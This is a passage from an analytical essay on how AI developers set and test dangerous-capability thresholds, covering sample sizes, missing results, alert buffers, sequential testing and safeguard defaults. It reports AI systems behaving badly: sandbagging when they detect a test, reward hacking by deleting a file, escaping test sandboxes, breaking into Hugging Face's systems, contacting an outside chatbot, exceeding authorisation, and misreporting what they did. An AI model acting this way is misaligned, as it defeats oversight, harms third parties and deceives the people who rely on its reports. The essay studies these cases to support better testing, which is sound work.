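where c is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 25 versions per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the developer needs roughly 3,100 prompts to do the work of 915 independent ones. The prompts must also resemble the requests that the model will receive in use. A clean result on unrepresentative prompts sets no limit on the harm rate elsewhere, however many there are.

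Capability tests must also cut the odds by a factor of L × O, but the three sample sizes do not apply to them, because those describe how often a model misbehaves and a capability threshold concerns whether it can do something at all. A capability test can also use far fewer trials if each one separates capable from incapable models well. Kaur gives the example of an expert team whose campaign to bring out a harmful behaviour would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine, and three independent failures cut them by a factor of more than 700. If the team would also succeed 85 percent of the time against an acceptable model, each failure cuts the odds by only a third, and it would take twelve failures to cut them by a factor of 100. Each campaign must start afresh, so a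 hundred messages from one expert, each based on the last reply, count as a single trial.

### When some of the tasks are missing

The calculations so far assume that the test is complete. Suppose testers have run only 70 of the 100 tasks when the decision is due, and the model has passed 35. If it would fail all the others, its full score is 35 percent. If it would pass them all, its full score is 65 percent. The 50 percent threshold lies between these bounds, so the test leaves the question undecided and the rule's default decides. For a test of N tasks, the worst-case bounds are

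passed / N ≤ full score ≤ (passed + missing) / N

The distance between them is simply the share of tasks that are missing.

A partial result can still show whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the model had passed 52 of the 70 tasks, failing all of the remaining 30 could not bring it below the threshold, and the developer could apply the safeguards at once. If it had passed 15, it could reach 45 at most, which is below the threshold for these 100 tasks. The margin for error still applies, however, so under the confidence-bound rule the developer could treat the model as below the threshold only if its best possible full score were 41 or less.

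People have long complained that such bounds are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. The economist Charles Manski later revived the approach. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong ones invite dispute. Agreement matters for a trigger because a developer and its critics may both have to accept the answer.

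The bounds widen as more results go missing. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 coding results was missing, and counting it as a success instead of a failure changed the estimated effect by only 0.42 percentage points. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) describe a run of Google's Gemini on a set of hacking exercises that stopped after 42 of 78 tasks. Even with every result from the finished part, the bounds would be 46 points apart. Qin and Tong refuse to fill in the missing results. Counting the unfinished tasks as failures would record failures that nobody observed, and leaving the run out would change which models the comparison covers.

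Extrapolating from a partial score can give a result that is too high or too low, because the missing tasks may differ from the finished ones. In the example, 35 passes out of 70 would become 50 out of 100, which is exactly the threshold. But testers often finish the short tasks first. If the remaining 30 are long and the model would pass only a fifth of them, its full score is 41. If testers instead began with the tasks that a computer can grade, and the model would pass 70 percent of the rest, its full score is 56.

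Results also go missing for reasons connected with the model's answers. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, request limits and safety refusals as common causes of missing results, and presents all three as examples of data lost at random. That is reasonable for slow connections but doubtful for refusals, because a model is more likely to refuse questions about the dangerous capabilities being tested.

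Other researchers found that their missing data was not random. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing advice, 3.1 percent of the answers were unusable. For one model, the share ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 percent depending on what the prompt included about the client's identity. Because so few answers were missing, assuming the worst case barely changed the results. *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models assess their own limits, had more missing data. In one experiment, requests to the models failed for 28 percent of the data. On the completed cases, an intervention reduced a failure rate by 72.9 percent. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowered this reduction to 55.5 percent, and a moderate allowance for non-random losses gave a range from 12.3 to 77.8 percent. A standard correction, which reweights the completed cases to represent the missing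 ones, left the figure at 72.9 percent, but it can adjust only for differences that the researchers recorded.

Testers can estimate the full score from the finished tasks if they run the tasks in random order and stop for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a deadline. The finished tasks are then a fair sample of the whole. If a model passes 35 of the 70 tasks finished in a 100-task test, its full score would probably lie between about 44 and 56 percent. This is much narrower than the range of 35 to 65 percent that covers every possible result on the unfinished tasks, though still too wide to settle a 50 percent threshold. Randomizing the order takes almost no extra effort, so testers who may run out of time should do it.

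### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

When a model completes a realistic version of a dangerous task, it has shown that it can do the task. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right prompts and tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that models often succeed with better elicitation after failing without tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

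Successes need checking too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave the expected output of a hacking exercise without opening the file that contained it, evidently because it had seen the answer in training. In another test, a model that was supposed to reproduce a file's contents deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. Once testers have ruled out such explanations, one success can be decisive. If capable models reliably succeed and only 5 percent of incapable models appear to, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. By contrast, Kaur points out that when harmful output is rare, seeing none in a set of prompts hardly changes the odds that the model could produce it under some other procedure.

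Testers can make failures more informative with a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. Suppose their method brings out the ability in half of the attempts on the control. Each independent failure on the new model then cuts the odds that it has the ability by at most a factor of two, so testers need at least seven failures to cut the odds by a factor of 100. Without the control, they cannot know how much a failure should lower the odds. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate.

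An elicitation method that works on a good control may still fail on the new model. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it fails to bring out the ability, for example because the model detects the test and underperforms. A capable model would then have at least a one in ten chance of failing every attempt, so no number of failures could cut the odds that the model is capable by more than a factor of ten. To cut them by a factor of 100, the developer must be at least 99 percent sure that its elicitation works on the model it is testing. For the most dangerous capabilities, doubt about elicitation is likely to limit how far the odds can be cut long before the number of tasks does.

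A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, may depend heavily on failures of this kind. Google DeepMind published one to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It relied partly on tests in which the model showed limited stealth and limited awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an assessment by six outside reviewers. Two of them tried to estimate how strongly the test results supported the conclusion. They found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

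### Disputes over the loss ratio and the prior

That experience supports the objection that nobody knows the right loss ratio or prior odds to use in the Bayesian rule, and that people with an interest in the decision will choose figures that suit them. Kaur's loss ratio of 100 is only an illustration. A company that loses money with every week of delay may put it at 10, while a critic who fears a pandemic may put it at 10,000.

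Better tests will not settle the part of this dispute that is about values. Manski argues that values are unavoidable whenever uncertain science informs a policy, and JCGM leaves the choice of acceptance limits to business or policy. Gekker and colleagues warn that an AI test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to very risky decisions, while one that is too strict restricts useful models and may lose people's trust before a real danger appears.

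But a developer still makes this choice when using a rule that doesn't state a loss ratio. According to *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), fixed thresholds and guard bands can be seen as approximations to a rule based on costs. In the 100-task example, with even prior odds, the confidence-bound rule corresponds to a loss ratio between about 25 and 37, and the simple comparison to a ratio of about 1. Anyone who uses the simple comparison is acting as if releasing a dangerous model were hardly worse than restricting a safe one, which few people would openly defend.

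The dispute also affects the size of the test far less than disagreement about how rare the harm is, because the required number of clean trials grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and even prior odds, raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials, from 9,204 to about 18,400.

A developer can also report the loss ratio at which its decision would change. With 46 passes out of 100 and even prior odds, that ratio is about 5. People who disagree about whether the true ratio is 50 or 5,000 can then agree that the model should have the safeguards. Someone who won't assign prior odds can compare the worst outcomes instead. If the evidence leaves the question open and a missed crossing would be worse than a false alarm, applying the safeguards limits the worst possible loss.

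The prior is the weaker part of the rule. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer that starts with odds of 1 to 100 or lower needs no evidence, because L × O is then at most 1. A sufficiently confident developer could therefore use the formula to justify skipping the test. It is safer to settle both numbers while designing the test, turn them into a cutoff such as 38 passes out of 100, and publish the cutoff before anyone sees a score. Gekker and colleagues recommend the same timing for capability thresholds, because arguments during design do much less damage than arguments over a finished result.

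## Testing in stages, with early alerts and deadlines

A developer cannot run a thousand-task test or a series of expert campaigns on every version of every model. Most versions are nowhere near a threshold, and cheap tests can usually establish that. A staged rule saves the slow tests for the models that need them and sets a date by which someone must decide:

1. Screen every model. The training team compares the model's compute and its scores on quick benchmarks with limits fixed in advance. A model under every limit needs no further tests until the next check. The screen fails if the model has a dangerous speciality that the benchmarks do not cover.
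2. Compare the remaining models with an alert threshold. Evaluation staff test the dangerous capability more directly. A score at the alert threshold, which lies below the real one, starts full testing and a clock. The alert fails if a model can pass both levels between two checks.
3. Finish full testing by the deadline. Testers need a version of the model with its refusals reduced, expert graders and enough computing time. This stage fails if they start late or run out of time.
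4. Make the determination. A named official or committee, separate from the team that built the model, applies the cutoff to the results. This fails if the decider can reinterpret the cutoff after seeing the score.
5. Apply the default if the deadline passes without a determination. The developer treats the model as past the threshold, or stops work on it. This fails if the same people can keep extending the deadline.

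A developer that must stop while test results are missing has a reason to fund the testers properly and start them early. If it may carry on instead, every slow test gives it more time.

### Cheap tests first

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. A company can follow light rules as long as its model meets three conditions. The model must score below set limits on benchmarks of general ability, score below further limits on quick tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these conditions, the fuller rules apply immediately.

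METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores to help companies choose them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 percent and the older GPT-4o 57.4 percent. A company that set its limit at 50 percent would start fuller testing well before its model reached expert level. The company also forecasts how much training compute would push its models past the limits, to get some warning.

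In full testing, staff look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, then try to make the model do them. They should try as hard as a criminal who had stolen the weights would. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the test report and decide which capabilities they can rule out. If they cannot rule one out, the company must add the required safeguards or halt.

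The template gives a company four weeks from the start of full testing to confirm that its security is adequate for the model's capabilities. If it cannot, it must halt further frontier development until it can. Four weeks is enough for most skills tests but not for a trial with human participants. A company can also delay the deadline by starting full testing late, so it would be safer to count the four weeks from when the model first exceeds a limit.

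METR also allows a company to argue that its model lacks a capability because the model is generally weaker than one that has already been tested. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, made this a formal presumption in its 2025 framework. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is also below it.

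Comparing a new model with one already cleared is a sensible way for a small developer to save effort, but it carries over any mistake in the original clearance. If testers cleared the reference model with weak elicitation, every model that relied on the comparison needs to be reassessed. The comparison can also miss new kinds of ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that has learned to operate a computer or reason at length may need separate tests even if it appears weaker on traditional benchmarks. Some developers exempt models trained with little compute from the assessments, but not specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

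### Google's alerts and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Google sets alert thresholds below them to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How far below they should be therefore depends on how long Google expects to wait between assessments and how fast its models are improving.

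When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. This avoids repeated work on alerts that come much too early, but it also lets the company raise the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Google could reduce that temptation by applying the new threshold only to later models and publishing its reasons for the change.

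Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels. Like alerts, they lie below the critical levels, but they mark a less serious harm ("significant" rather than "severe") and have their own requirements. Google has set tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction and for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to work against its developers unnoticed. Models at a tracked level require an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and those at a critical level also require a safety case.

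The framework leaves Google a lot of discretion. If progress makes the safety buffer too small, Google "may" test more often or adjust its alerts, and the framework sets no time limit for the response plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Most companies used similarly loose wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for major steps like pausing development. This wording leaves room for judgement when the science is uncertain, but if a developer may skip a stage, the framework does not guarantee a test, a deadline or a default action.

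### From fixed intervals to checks on each change

The first frameworks scheduled tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the arithmetic, it doubles the effective compute of a given training run. In 2023 Anthropic promised a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the extra training that follows the main run. Google DeepMind (2024) said tests had to be frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level.

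The interval between tests also sets a minimum size for the safety buffer. With tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model just under the alert threshold at one test may have almost four times as much effective compute at the next. So even with perfect tests, the alert threshold must be at least a factor of four below the real one in effective compute. With Google DeepMind's interval, the factor was six.

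Under its current framework, Google fully assesses a new model before its first external deployment, except for some low-risk deployments such as sharing it with a few trusted testers. After each later round of fine-tuning, staff check whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities or become materially better. They repeat the full assessment if the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't set a fixed multiple of effective compute at which testing must be repeated. Anthropic's 2026 policy has moved towards periodic reports in which the company argues that the overall risk is under control. METR's template keeps the older rule of full testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

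Checking each change can catch a sudden improvement that a scheduled test would find months later, and it avoids the difficult task of estimating effective compute. But outsiders can no longer tell whether a test was due. When critics asked whether the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations covered the stronger Deep Think update, they were disputing whether an improvement was large enough to require a new test. Developers could avoid much of this problem by testing both after every material change and on fixed dates, so that a wrong judgement about one update lasts only until the next scheduled test.

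### OpenAI's reviews and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reviews its models at the points where they gain access to more people and systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

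During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment and monitors its work. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Employees then use the model for ordinary tasks, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. Staff also review warnings from the internal deployment, which adds evidence from real use.

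OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and a committee of the board provides oversight. But under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level and during development for those at the "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

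A review before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls blocking their internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The test caused the harm, so testing needs its own safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

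Detecting a problem is of limited use if stopping the model takes hours. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

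Precautions can also delay the evidence. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. The suspension was reasonable, but a developer that suspends tests may reach its deadline without results, even if the testers did nothing wrong.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September shows that a review before release can stop a launch. The company had planned to release the model in October and integrate it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model exceeded its authorisation, was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had done.

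OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI accepted a costly delay because of its own test results, despite heavy competitive pressure. But its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the standard only in words, saying that the scrapped version "didn't quite meet the bar". Without a published score, outsiders could not tell from the announcement how far short that version fell or what its successor would need to achieve.

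### How far below the threshold to set the alert

The safety buffer has to cover any improvement in the developer's models before the safeguards are ready, and any amount by which the test underestimates them. Let m be the measured capability and T the threshold. Suppose the true capability is at most e times the measured value, the developer needs D days to finish testing and apply the safeguards, and capability doubles every d days. By the end of that period, capability could reach

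m × e × 2^(D/d)

To keep this below T, the developer must act before m reaches the alert threshold A:

A = T / (e × 2^(D/d))

Growth here refers to the developer's newest models in training. A finished model also improves as people find better prompts and tools, but usually more slowly.

With a threshold of eight hours on METR's time horizon, a doubling time of four months and a delay of 45 days, the alert should be set at about 6.2 hours if the measurement is exact. If the true horizon could be 1.5 times the measured one, the alert should be set at about 4.1 hours. Using METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023 changes these figures only slightly. The table shows the effect of faster progress and of longer gaps between tests.

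| Doubling time | Total delay | Alert if the measurement is exact | Alert with an error factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 45 days | 6.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 131 days | 45 days | 6.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 90 days | 45 days | 5.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 131 days | 225 days | 2.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

The last row is for a developer that tests every six months. A model could pass the alert threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, so the developer must add the interval of about 180 days to the 45 days it needs to respond. Frequent cheap tests let the developer set the alert much closer to the real threshold, so fewer harmless models go through full testing.

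An error factor of 1.5 may be too small. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. With that factor, the 131-day doubling time and a 45-day delay, the alert would be set at about 2.8 hours. Weak elicitation would lower the alert level further. Google treats AI research as a partial exception because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into using its models for that work than it does itself, so it can use its own researchers' progress as evidence alongside the tests.

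The European Union's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but lets the companies that sign it choose the size. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that may fail. The formula covers capability growth and measurement error but not safeguard failure, so a company that expects users to bypass its filters needs stronger protection as well as an earlier alert. Stelling and colleagues also argue for margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

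### When a new model jumps the buffer

The formula assumes steady growth, but developers test separate models, and one model can be much better than the last. On METR's version 1.1 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the formula predicts growth of about 50 percent over that period, but the measured horizon more than doubled.

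With an eight-hour threshold and an alert at 6.3 hours, Opus 4.5 would have scored below the alert and Opus 4.6 above the threshold, with no model in between, so the developer would have had no warning. With an alert at 4.2 hours, Opus 4.5 would have triggered full testing. Some of the jump may be measurement error, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. That estimate is between the 6.3-hour alert and the threshold, but it would still have left the developer little time to prepare.

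A developer can allow for this by estimating J, the largest plausible ratio between one tested model and the next:

A = T / (e × the larger of J and 2^(D/d))

If J is 2.25 and the error factor is 1.5, an eight-hour threshold needs an alert at about 2.4 hours. J comes from past models and may not hold for the next one, which may use far more compute or a new training method. Forecasts from smaller training runs help if performance follows a smooth curve. METR's template uses these forecasts before training starts. The developer must argue that the planned increase in scale will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and an outside party must approve the argument.

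Testing checkpoints during training also makes the jumps smaller. The Frontier Model Forum describes tasks that give partial credit, which can show progress before a model completes a whole dangerous task. If a model still skips the buffer, the developer should apply the safeguards immediately, because the time the alert was meant to provide is already gone.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

More frequent tests shorten the delay but create more chances for a misleading result. Researchers running clinical trials have the same problem when they analyse results while patients are still joining. If a drug has no effect, one analysis at the 5 percent significance level has a 5 percent chance of giving a false signal. Five evenly spaced analyses of the accumulating data, each at the 5 percent level, have about a 14 percent chance of giving at least one. That is lower than the 23 percent chance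 for five separate trials because each repeated analysis includes the earlier data.

Sequential tests keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent by making each analysis stricter. Under Stuart Pocock's rule, researchers who plan five analyses use a significance level of about 1.6 percent each time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with an extremely strict level, about 0.0005 percent, and relaxing it to about 4.1 percent by the last analysis, so the final decision is almost the same as in an ordinary trial. Gordon Lan and David DeMets later showed how to divide the 5 percent among analyses as data arrive, without fixing the number of analyses in advance. This suits AI testers who do not know how many results they will have before a deadline.

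Clinical researchers mainly use these limits to avoid approving a drug that does not work. An AI developer should use them to avoid missing a model that has reached the threshold, so it should be strict about clearing a model early. Suppose testers run 100 tasks in random order, with a threshold of 50 percent, and check the results after every 20. If they clear the model as soon as the upper 95 percent confidence bound falls below the threshold, they will clear a model exactly at the threshold about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 25 if they check only once, at the end.

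Under an O'Brien–Fleming rule for this test, the testers clear the model only if its passes are at least nine below half the number of tasks attempted. That allows at most 1 pass after 20 tasks, 11 after 40, 21 after 60, 31 after 80 and 41 after 100. A model exactly at the threshold then has a 5 to 6 percent chance of being cleared. The testers can still finish early if the model is well below the threshold, since one with a true score of 30 percent has a more than 80 percent chance of being cleared within 60 tasks.

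Early alerts need less protection against false signals. A false alert leads to perhaps two weeks of extra testing, which is usually acceptable if missing a threshold crossing would be many times worse. Similarly, committees that monitor clinical trials often stop a trial for signs of harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop it for benefit. False alerts should still be limited, because staff who deal with them constantly may stop taking alerts seriously.

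Tests during training do not fit the clinical formulas exactly, because each checkpoint is a slightly different model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour across training steps and using them to decide whether to continue a run. This is a good use of repeated testing, but it would be a mistake to test ten checkpoints and clear the one with the most reassuring score on the basis of that score, since the lowest of ten noisy scores is probably below that checkpoint's true value.

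Retraining a model after a failed review raises the same problem. The new version gets another chance to pass by luck. If staff used the failed tests to guide the retraining, it may also have improved more on those tests than in ordinary use. A stricter cutoff for the retest reduces the chance of a lucky pass, and staff can use tests they set aside beforehand to check whether the improvement is real.

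## Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

A provisional trigger covers cases where results are worrying but inconclusive when a determination is due. The developer applies the safeguards because it cannot rule out a crossing, states openly that the question is undecided, and keeps testing.

An ordinary trigger imposes the duty once someone determines that the model is past the threshold, while a provisional trigger imposes it as soon as the developer can no longer make a good case that the model is below. The confidence-bound rule is a numerical version of the provisional trigger. If the threshold is 50 percent, a model that passes 46 of 100 tasks gets the safeguards, because a model whose true score is above 50 percent could easily have scored 46. Developers rarely have such a clean number and usually reach the same conclusion from a mix of test scores and expert opinion.

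If later results confirm the crossing, the safeguards stay and the provisional status ends. If they rule it out, the developer can consider lifting the safeguards, which a later section covers.

### Release, release under safeguards, or wait

The default determines who has to prove what while the question is open, and who pays if the tests take a long time.

| Default | Who must prove what | Who bears the cost of delay |
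|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary precautions | Testers must show that the model has crossed the threshold | The public, which is exposed to the risk until they do |
| Release under the stricter safeguards | The developer must show that the safeguards would be adequate even if the model had crossed | The developer, which pays for the safeguards, and legitimate users whose requests they block |
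| Hold the model back | The developer must show that the model is below the threshold | The developer, which loses revenue, and customers, who go without the model |

A practical advantage of releasing under safeguards is that safeguards are often easier to test than dangerous capabilities. Testers can attack a filter thousands of times and count how often it fails, but nobody can safely run the full experiment on whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help.

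A simple calculation shows when this default makes sense. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and M the expected harm from releasing such a model with ordinary precautions. The safeguards cost S and let through a share r of that harm. Waiting costs W and, for simplicity, prevents all of it. The expected costs are

ordinary release: P × M

release under safeguards: S + P × r × M

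waiting: W

Suppose M is 100, S is 1, W is 5, and the safeguards stop 90 percent of the harm. Ordinary release has the lowest expected loss if P is below about 1 percent, and waiting has the lowest if P is above 40 percent. Between those values, the developer should release under safeguards. If the safeguards stop only half of the harm, that range shrinks to between 2 and 8 percent. If they stop only a tenth, releasing under safeguards never has the lowest expected loss. The numbers are invented, but the range depends on how well the safeguards work, so a developer that relies on a provisional trigger has to test its safeguards as seriously as it tests the model.

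A model can do damage during development, so holding back its release does not always prevent harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. To prevent cyberattacks, a developer that delays release also has to restrict what staff do with the model in the meantime.

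### Two biology decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic considered this too close to its level of concern to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. However, the trial tested only planning, and Anthropic had no study showing how much the model would help a novice with the practical work.

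Anthropic added classifiers, smaller models that check conversations and block dangerous ones, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them and required a second person to approve certain actions. On the same day, it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard. People using Sonnet 4 had scored 42 percent in the same trial.

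Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed the ASL-3 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, even after a large randomised trial, Anthropic lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had met or passed the cutoffs on all but one of the company's ASL-3 tests for chemical and biological weapons. That result strengthened the case for keeping the safeguards on new models.

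A provisional trigger also fails if the safeguards have a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, though not above "low". To the extent that the gap left dangerous requests unfiltered, Anthropic was releasing models with weaker precautions than it believed.

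On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level. It had expert assessments and tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but no proof that novices would succeed in a real laboratory.

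*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started to prepare the month before, as its models approached the threshold. For ChatGPT agent, the company used refusal training, automated monitoring of biological conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and rewards for reporting weaknesses.

Almost fourteen months later, the biology label was still provisional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the new model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Astra exceeded OpenAI's cutoffs on three of four tests, but two of those three may be saturated. On one of those two, Astra passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, which raised its score from 63 percent to 90 percent, against a cutoff of 80 percent. The higher score is a sensible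 upper bound for a safety decision, but it gives little idea of what the model can do.

### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI settled its later decision on cyberattacks in less than four weeks. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of strong test results, the company concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced the next day that it could not rule this out. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

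OpenAI combined two of the defaults. It let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet those requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

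*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow down because of its own model's capabilities, but questions whether it acted in time. In the preceding three weeks, agents in OpenAI's evaluations had escaped their test environments at least three times. Those agents were running with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Even so, tightening security only after seeing the results is too late, so a developer needs to secure the test as if the model had already crossed the threshold.

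On 18 August, OpenAI's position was still that Astra "may" have crossed the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave more detail about how the precautions affected development. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

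If OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The deadline and default are much clearer than in most decisions about whole models, probably because a paused job is easy to restart.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after it had put the new requirements in place. On 1 September, 25 days after its first statement, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra was at the Critical level. It had three main kinds of evidence:

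- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100 percent on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that exposure to the answers had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw that testers had given it and succeeded by recalling a different one.
- **A fresh test.** OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.
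- **Expert trials.** OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that were both well protected and widely used. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas, because the threshold concerns what it can do alone. It broke into both.

The expert trials probably contributed most to the change in status, because they most closely matched the wording of the threshold. They also show how a determination can depend on a detail of the test. Astra first broke into a version of the browser that the experts later found lacked some of the released product's protections. They then had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If the trials had stopped after the first success, the evidence that Astra could defeat a well-protected system would have been much weaker.

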